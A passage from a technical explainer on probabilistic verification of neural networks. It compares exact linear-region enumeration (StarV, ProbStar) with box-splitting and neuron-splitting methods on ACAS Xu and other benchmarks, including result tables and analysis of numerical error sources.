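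The two calculations may have used different means or standard deviations, but Tran and colleagues don't state the sampling distribution. Their results for properties 3 and 4 don't help identify it, because every input in those boxes is violating, so any distribution on the box would give a rate of 1. A small mismatch could explain the gap. Suppose the violating inputs are those beyond a single plane far from the mean. A probability of $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$ puts the plane 4.29 standard deviations away, and $4 \times 10^{-7}$ puts it 4.94 away. A sampler with standard deviations 13% smaller than StarV's would produce the whole gap. This is only an illustration, because the shape of the violating set is unknown.

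Facet errors are a less likely explanation. The average violating region has a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, so the regions are small, but they need not be thin. A five-dimensional cube with this probability covers about 1% of the distribution along each axis. Near the mean, its sides are about 0.0086 long in star coefficients, or 8,600 times Gurobi's default tolerance. Moving all ten of its facets outwards by $10^{-6}$ would raise its probability by only about 0.12%. Moving one facet outwards by $10^{-6}$ would make a region 23 times too large only if the region were less than $5 \times 10^{-8}$ wide. For facet errors to be the explanation, most of the violating probability would have to lie in regions this thin, and their union would have to be thin too, because errors on shared facets cancel.

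Errors in the integration routine could explain the gap only if they are systematic, since random errors would largely cancel over so many regions. One possible source is the singular covariance matrix of an ACAS Xu region. Tran does not explain how StarV handles it. Numerical software often adds a small number to the diagonal of such a matrix, which is equivalent to moving each facet by an independent random amount. If these shifts have a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$, a slab of width $10^{-7}$ becomes, on average, about six times its true width. The fix has almost no effect on a compact region, so this explanation also depends on the regions being thin.

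A loose error tolerance is another possible cause. The function for Gaussian probabilities in SciPy, a widely used Python library, has a default absolute error tolerance of $10^{-5}$, about 90,000 times the average probability of these regions. Nothing published shows that StarV uses this function or this setting.

Other published results don't settle the question. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the ProbStar method on the same network and property and compared it with their own method, which sorts boxes of inputs into safe, unsafe and undecided. The table shows violation probabilities converted from the safe probabilities they report.

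| Calculation for network 1.6, property 2 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| StarV, exact mode | $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| StarV, filtered mode, over the whole Gaussian | $3.88 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0673 |
| Ten million samples (95% confidence) | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| ProbStar, as run by Li and colleagues | 0.0028 | 0.0663 |
| Boxes of Li and colleagues | 0 | 0.0153 |

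The ProbStar run gives a lower limit of 0.0028, which is 310 times StarV's exact result and 7,000 times the sampling estimate. If all three calculations used the same distribution and specification, at least two would be wrong. The upper limits of the two filtered runs are within 2% of each other, which suggests similar input distributions, but the lower limits differ by a factor of about 700. The box method is consistent with all the others, so it can't show which is right. It ignores boxes with probability below $10^{-5}$, and StarV's entire violation probability could fit in one such box.

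Li and colleagues also write that an output is unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas property 2 fails when it has the highest. The intruder is far away and slow in this box, so "clear of conflict" should usually have the lowest score, and most inputs would be unsafe under their wording. But their results show at least 98% of the probability to be safe, so they probably tested the usual property and described it wrongly.

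The violation rates from Marzari and colleagues don't help here either, because their confidence intervals for the ACAS Xu networks are 2.83 percentage points wide on average, about 3,000 times StarV's result, and the rates are for uniformly distributed inputs.

### Finding the cause

A single sampling run that draws inputs from StarV's own distribution could identify the source of the gap. For each sample, one runs the network and records the activation pattern and whether the output is unsafe. One then looks up the stored region with that pattern and tests whether the sample satisfies its inequalities. Each sample needs only one test, because its pattern matches at most one of the 80,621 regions.

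If StarV's total is correct, about 91 of ten million samples should fall inside the stored regions. If about 91 samples satisfy the regions' inequalities but only four produce unsafe outputs, the inequalities are wrong. If only about four satisfy the inequalities, the integrals are too large. If about 91 satisfy the inequalities and produce unsafe outputs, StarV was right and the original samples came from a different distribution.

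Tran and colleagues took 223 seconds to run ten million samples, about a sixth as long as the exact run. They warn that sampling can run into memory problems when violations are rare, but a program can process the samples in batches and keep only the counts. Measuring a probability $p$ to within about 10% takes around $100/p$ samples, which is 11 million if StarV's value of $p$ is correct and 250 million if the value from the first sampling run is correct. At the same speed, 250 million samples would take about an hour and a half.

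Multi-level splitting needs far fewer samples than ordinary sampling for rare events. *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks* adapts it to neural networks. The method starts with ordinary samples, keeps those that come closest to violating the specification, and uses a random walk to generate more samples at least as close. It repeats this with stricter and stricter limits, then multiplies the fractions that pass each one to estimate the probability of a violation. If a tenth of the samples pass each time, seven rounds are enough to reach a probability of $4 \times 10^{-7}$. However, samples from a random walk depend on one another, so the error is harder to judge than with independent samples.

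One can check the integration routine alone by recomputing individual regions with another method. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (2020) compares several methods on six randomly chosen activation patterns from a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, which it uses as an ACAS Xu example. It notes that such a region is convex, so it does not split the input distribution into separate peaks for a sampler to find. It also notes that a neural network's constraints involve all the inputs together, so one can't divide the problem into smaller independent ones.

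Another way to find systematic errors is to cut a region in two with an arbitrary plane and check that the probabilities of the two parts add up to that of the whole. If the routine adds a fixed amount to every result, the parts will total more than the whole. The test takes only three integrals per region, so it is practical to run on a few hundred regions.

### Preventing the error

The most thorough remedy is to use rational arithmetic for the whole computation, from the inequalities to the volumes, which avoids rounding entirely. Every operation takes longer because the numbers become long. A row that combines six layers of single-precision weights can need a few hundred binary digits. Using exact arithmetic only where rounding error could change the outcome of a floating-point comparison limits the extra time. The resulting volume is exact for the ideal network, but not for the program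 that runs in practice, which rounds. Gaussian probabilities are not rational numbers, so they would still need numerical integration with guaranteed error bounds.

Some of the solver's decisions can be checked without an exact solver. To confirm that a predicate $G\alpha \le g$ with all coefficients between $-1$ and $1$ is empty, one takes the nonnegative multipliers $\lambda$ that the solver returns with its verdict. Every permitted $\alpha$ would have to satisfy $\lambda^\top G\alpha \le \lambda^\top g$, and the left-hand side cannot be smaller than minus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\lambda^\top G$. The set is therefore certainly empty if

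$$\lambda^\top g < -\sum_j \bigl|(\lambda^\top G)_j\bigr| .$$

This test works even if the solver has rounded $\lambda$, as long as the program rounds the two sides in the safe direction. It takes little more than one vector-matrix multiplication.

An alternative that avoids numbers with many digits is to compute inner and outer volumes. If $\delta$ is a proven limit on how far each facet may be from its true position, moving all of a region's facets inwards by $\delta$ gives a lower bound on its volume, and moving them outwards by $\delta$ gives an upper bound. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the slab's width lies between 0 and $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which correctly shows that its volume is unknown at this precision. For the compact five-dimensional cube, the bounds are within about 0.12% of the true volume.

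Measuring each region twice doubles the time of the volume step, but this step is quick for plain volumes with five inputs. The upper bound is valid but slightly too large, because the enlarged regions overlap. It must also include the sets that the program discarded as too thin, except those that are certainly empty.

The partition check takes longer, but it can also detect a facet whose computed position differs between two neighbouring regions. It cannot detect a shift that is the same in both regions, or an error in the specification's inequalities, so the violation volume can still be wrong when the check passes.

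Sampling can detect those errors too, because it runs the network directly and uses none of the computed facets. Boetius and colleagues offer a check that also avoids sampling noise. Their method calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability without listing linear regions. Their guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so a program has to round the lower bound down and the upper bound up to keep it.

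## Stopping early, and bounding the volume with boxes

An enumeration that stops halfway can still give guaranteed limits on the violation probability $p$, as long as it keeps account of the inputs it has not reached. Let $V$ be the probability of the violating regions measured so far, and $M$ the probability of the unexplored part of the input box. Anything from none to all of the unexplored part may violate the specification, so

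$$V \;\le\; p \;\le\; V + M .$$

SpaceScanner gives the same interval in another form. Converse and colleagues call the tool an anytime algorithm because a user can stop it at any moment.

How fast $M$ shrinks depends on the order in which the sets are processed. The star-set algorithm processes one layer at a time, so no set reaches the output until the last layer, and stopping before then leaves every input unexplored. Following one set to the output before starting on the next produces finished regions almost at once. The waiting sets, which may be at different layers, together cover the unexplored inputs, so a program can always continue with the most probable one.

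### StarV's filter

StarV's faster mode drops every intermediate set whose probability falls below a chosen threshold, and the dropped sets make up $M$. Tran and colleagues report these results with a threshold of $10^{-5}$:

| Network and property | Final sets, exact | Final sets, filtered | Time, exact | Time, filtered | Exact probability | Filtered interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, property 2 | 376,352 | 4,874 | 1,287 s | 228 s | $9.07 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.88 \times 10^{-6}$ to 0.0538 |
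| 1.7, property 3 | 500 | 190 | 7.5 s | 6.6 s | 0.986574 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 |
| 1.9, property 4 | 471 | 142 | 7.2 s | 5.4 s | 0.989244 | 0.989244 to 0.989244 |

On network 1.6, the filter leaves 1/77 as many sets, but the run is only 5.6 times faster. The time per final set rises from 3.4 to 47 milliseconds, probably because StarV also has to compute the probabilities of intermediate sets. Tran and colleagues warn that this filtering may take a lot of computation, though they report speed-ups of up to 10 times.

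The width of the interval for network 1.6 is almost 6,000 times the exact value. (It covers only the input box, not the whole Gaussian.) The threshold is larger than the violation probability, so the filter would drop any set that consists only of violating inputs. The lower limit therefore comes from the violating corners of sets that are mostly safe.

The probability is spread unevenly across the regions. The 4,874 remaining sets, 1.3% of the full number, hold about 95% of the input set's probability. The upper limit for network 1.7 is slightly too low, so the 95% may be off too. A filter like this works well when several percent of the inputs, or nearly all of them, violate the specification, as on networks 1.7 and 1.9. It can't measure a violation probability of $10^{-5}$, because that is smaller than the probability left unexplored.

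Running the approximate star algorithm on each dropped set could narrow the interval without splitting the sets further. Any set it proves safe no longer counts towards $M$.

### Sorting boxes into safe and violating

If a program can prove large sets safe without splitting them at neurons, it doesn't need the linear regions at all. It can cut the input space into boxes and try to prove each one entirely safe or entirely violating. Boetius and colleagues built their verifier, PV, on this idea. Its core algorithm works as follows:

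1. Start with a single box, the whole input space, and with limits of 0 and 1 on the violation probability.
2. Take a batch of the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities.
3. For each of them, compute a range that contains all of the network's outputs on that box.
4. If the range shows that every input in the box is violating, add the box's probability to the lower limit. If it shows that every input is safe, subtract the probability from the upper limit.
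5. Cut each box that is still undecided in half along one input, and return to step 2.

The method computes the probabilities of boxes rather than the volumes of general polytopes. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its interval. The method also works for mixtures of distributions with independent inputs and for Bayesian networks, which describe dependent inputs. For a Gaussian with correlated inputs, Boetius and colleagues put a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent standard normal variables into the correlated inputs.

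The output ranges in step 3 come from CROWN, which replaces each unstable ReLU with linear lower and upper bounds. Carrying these bounds through the layers gives two affine functions of the input that enclose the network's output over the box. An affine function's minimum over a box can be found without a linear program, by setting each input to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. The maximum uses the opposite ends.

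In the earlier small network on the unit square, outputs of at least ½ are unsafe. On the box with $x_1$ between ¾ and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and ¼, the second neuron is always on, so $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The first neuron is unstable, but $h_1$ is never negative, so the output is at least $x_1 - x_2$, which is at least ½ on this box. The whole box is therefore violating, although the boundary between two linear regions runs through it. In the left quarter of the square, where $x_1 \le \tfrac14$, both pre-activations range from $-1$ to ¼, and the upper linear functions add up to $(2x_1 + 1)/5$, which is at most 0.3. This one calculation proves the whole quarter safe, although it includes parts of three linear regions.

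### When the two limits meet

The interval is valid at every stage if the output ranges are valid, apart from floating-point error. Boetius and colleagues prove that the two limits also converge to the true probability under further conditions:

- The output range must shrink to a point as the box does. Both CROWN and plain interval arithmetic have this property.
- The splitting rule must not neglect any input forever. Always cutting the longest edge satisfies this.
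- The selection rule must eventually reach every box with positive probability, as taking the most probable boxes does.
- The output must not equal the specification's limit on a set of positive probability, because no amount of splitting would decide the boxes there.

The splitting rule Boetius and colleagues used in their experiments does not satisfy these conditions. It tries each input in turn, estimates the output ranges of the two halves with interval arithmetic, and cuts where the result looks best, so it could leave some input uncut forever. They also tested a version that periodically cuts the longest edge. This version satisfies the conditions and performed about as well, so the proof applies after a small change to the program.

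The algorithm can converge without reaching the exact value in finite time. In the small network, two sides of the violating set are slanted, so any finite number of boxes leaves gaps along them. Squares of side ¼ put the violation rate between ¼ and ⅜, and squares of side ⅛ put it between $\tfrac{9}{32}$ and $\tfrac{11}{32}$. Exact enumeration gives the true value of $\tfrac{5}{16}$ from four regions.

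### Violation rates on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues measured property 2 under a uniform distribution, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. They compared their intervals with exact rates from ProVe_SLR, a counting tool that also splits boxes. ProVe_SLR can finish because it counts over a finite grid of inputs.

| | Network 4.3 | Network 4.9 | Network 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval after 10 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
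| Interval after 1 min | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Interval after 1 h | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

All nine intervals contain the exact rate. After one minute, they already show that network 4.3 violates the property on at least 0.6% of the box and network 5.8 on at least 1.5%. In 13 of 36 cases, the box algorithm reached a tighter upper limit in less time than ε-ProVe, a sampling tool. The box algorithm's limits are certain, while ε-ProVe's hold with 99.9% confidence.

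Slanted boundaries make the intervals narrow slowly. In five dimensions, halving the gap takes about 16 times as many boxes, so 60 times the running time should make the interval about $60^{1/4}$, or 2.8, times narrower. From one minute to one hour, the intervals for networks 4.3 and 5.8 both became 2.6 times narrower, and the interval for network 4.9 became 7.4 times narrower. If the interval for network 5.8 kept narrowing in proportion to the fourth root of the running time, making it ten times narrower than it was at one hour would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

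Enumerating exact regions is better for that kind of precision. The face-lattice method of Yang and colleagues enumerated all the regions in the property 2 box in about 12 minutes per network on average, using eight cores. Even if measuring the violating regions doubled that time, the exact rate would be available before the box algorithm's hour-long run ended. However, boxes give a useful interval within the first minute, before a layer-by-layer enumeration has produced any result.

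### The comparison with SpaceScanner

Boetius and colleagues also repeated a robustness study by Converse and colleagues on network 1.1. They chose 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory. For each reference input, they let the first two components vary by at most 5% of their full range and bounded the probability of each of the five advisories. The resulting 125 problems took an average of 21 seconds each, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, about 94 times as long, on more powerful hardware.

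The two sets of problems are similar but not identical. SpaceScanner's code isn't public, so its time comes from the original paper, and Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference inputs at random. The factor of 94 is too large for such differences to explain.

It is weaker evidence against using exact regions in general, because only two inputs vary. The linear regions are then polygons, and SyReNN divides a whole ACAS Xu slice into polygons in about a tenth of a second. Adding up their areas would give the exact probabilities of all five advisories at once. On slices of similar complexity, exact polygons would probably be faster than both SpaceScanner and boxes.

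### Splitting on neurons

The fastest yes-or-no verifiers for large networks split on the states of neurons instead of on inputs. Boetius and colleagues consider this promising, but warn that the resulting pieces aren't boxes, so their probabilities take much longer to compute. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neuron states anyway.

Each branch of the algorithm fixes some neurons as on or off and leaves the rest open. Linear bounds on the output and on the fixed neurons give two polytopes. The inner polytope contains only inputs that certainly belong to the branch and violate the specification, and the outer polytope contains every input that might. The probabilities of these polytopes are lower and upper limits on the branch's probability of violation, and adding the limits over all branches gives the interval for the whole network. The algorithm repeatedly takes the branch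 with the widest gap between its limits and splits it on an unstable neuron.

Suppose we split the small network on the second neuron but not the first. Where the second neuron is on, the output lies between $x_1 - x_2$ and $\tfrac32 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, which gives an inner area of ⅛ and an outer area of $\tfrac{5}{12}$. Where it is off, the output lies between 0 and $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$, so the areas are 0 and ¼. Adding the inner areas and the outer areas puts the violation rate between ⅛ and ⅔. If we also split both branches on the first neuron, every bound becomes exact and both limits equal $\tfrac{5}{16}$.

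When no unstable neurons remain, a branch is a single linear region, and its inner and outer polytopes coincide. There are finitely many regions, so the algorithm always finishes, unlike box splitting. In the worst case it enumerates every region, but it can stop much earlier on branches that the linear bounds prove safe.

The theory assumes exact probabilities for the polytopes, but Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by sampling. The program's guarantee is therefore statistical, with confidence above 99.99% on nearly all their problems.

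They compared their method with PV on benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem adds Gaussian noise to an input, and the method must decide whether the network's answer stays the same with a probability of at least 95%. The table gives the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes, with average times in brackets. For BaB-prob, it lists the results for the better of two rules for choosing the next neuron.

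| Benchmark | Inputs | PV (boxes) | BaB-prob (neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% (0.08 s) | 95% (21 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92% (20 s) | 100% (9 s) |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% (74 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| collins_rul | 400–800 | 94% (9 s) | 97% (5 s) |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 17% (99 s) | 59% (61 s) |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 7% (112 s) | 57% (57 s) |

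Splitting the input space into boxes does clearly better than splitting on neurons on ACAS Xu and on the benchmark with four inputs, but worse on the control tasks, which have just as few inputs. With 30 or more inputs, splitting on neurons always does better. Halving each of 30 inputs once gives about a billion boxes, while small noise around one input point may leave only a few neurons unstable.

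These are yes-or-no questions, which an interval from 0.96 to 1 is narrow enough to answer. The success rates therefore don't show how quickly either method would measure a probability to two or three digits.

### Fitting the boxes to the boundary

Instead of cutting undecided boxes in half, Li and colleagues choose cuts based on where the boundary between safe and violating inputs seems to lie. They sample inputs within an undecided box, run the network on them, and preferentially keep those with outputs near the unsafe limit. They then fit a regression tree, which repeatedly cuts the data at one value of one input variable so that the outputs on each side vary as little as possible. The leaves of the tree are boxes that tend to follow the boundary. CROWN classifies each leaf, and the method repeats the process on the most probable undecided box. The samples only affect where the method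 cuts, so a bad sample makes the search slower but can't make the interval wrong.

Li and colleagues compared these boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, with ProbStar on property 2 for nine ACAS Xu networks. Both methods ignored pieces with a probability below $10^{-5}$. The table shows violation probabilities converted from their safe probabilities.

| Network | ProbStar | Time | Hulls | Time |
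|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.28–6.63% | 316 s | 0–1.53% | 47 s |
| 2.2 | 1.96–10.75% | 430 s | 0.84–7.59% | 241 s |
| 2.9 | 0.03–12.04% | 747 s | 0.01–4.60% | 249 s |
| 3.1 | 3.05–8.61% | 274 s | 2.79–7.67% | 190 s |
| 3.6 | 2.08–12.03% | 577 s | 1.78–8.50% | 360 s |
| 3.7 | 0.23–8.84% | 465 s | 0.01–7.64% | 386 s |
| 4.1 | 0.10–8.50% | 347 s | 0.005–3.83% | 155 s |
| 4.7 | 2.08–12.15% | 436 s | 2.07–8.66% | 382 s |
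| 5.3 | 0–4.60% | 145 s | 0–2.66% | 81 s |

The hulls give a narrower interval than ProbStar in less time on all nine networks, but only the upper limit improves. ProbStar's lower limit is at least as high on every network, and about 20 times as high on network 4.1. The upper limit probably improves because CROWN can prove a large box safe in one calculation, while ProbStar cuts the same inputs into many regions and drops the small ones. The lower limit probably doesn't improve because exact regions follow the slanted boundary near the violating inputs, while boxes there have to shrink until they fall below the threshold. If both methods are sound and used the same distribution, one can combine ProbStar's lower limit with the hulls' upper limit, which gives 1.96% to 7.59% for network 2.2.

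The hulls were faster, though they ran on a graphics processor while ProbStar ran on ordinary processor cores. Without parallel computation, the hulls were still between 2.3 and 23 times faster. The 23-fold difference was on network 1.6, for which Li and colleagues had tried 250 combinations of settings to find the best one. That network is also the one where ProbStar's interval disagrees with the figures of Tran and colleagues.

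They prove that the method eventually makes the interval narrower than any chosen tolerance. In the experiments, however, they applied the tolerance of $10^{-5}$ to each undecided box instead of to the sum, so the intervals are up to 7.6 percentage points wide.

Plain box splitting, which always halves the longest edge, hit the two-hour time limit on all nine networks. Li and colleagues list no intervals for these runs, although a box splitter can report one whenever it stops. But they report intervals for a second experiment, on similar networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. On the tanh version of network 3.1, plain splitting took 1,413 seconds to reach an interval 1.55 percentage points wide, while the hull method reached 1.35 points in 68 seconds. ProbStar can't analyse these networks, because a tanh network has no linear regions.

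### More neurons and more inputs

How much computation a box method needs depends on the boundary between safe and violating inputs, and only indirectly on the number of neurons. Boetius and colleagues tested this on networks that predict from four census features whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. The time to check a fairness requirement hardly changed as they varied the hidden layer from 10 to 10,000 neurons, even though a layer of 10,000 neurons can cut a four-dimensional space into about $4 \times 10^{14}$ linear regions. The larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so their boundaries were probably no more complicated. A task that needs a large network might give a different result.

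PV scaled much worse with the number of inputs. With a hidden layer of ten neurons, it took less than 30 minutes for up to seven features but did not finish within an hour for eight. These features take only whole-number or categorical values, so box splitting eventually runs out of values to separate, whereas with continuous inputs it can continue indefinitely.

Li and colleagues went up to nine continuous inputs with a rocket-landing controller that has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and raised the threshold for ignored pieces to $10^{-3}$. Over two networks and two properties, the hulls gave intervals 8 to 65 percentage points wide, while ProbStar's were 36 to 83 points wide. The hulls gave the narrower interval in every case and were at least twice as fast, but a 65-point interval is too wide to be much use as a measurement.
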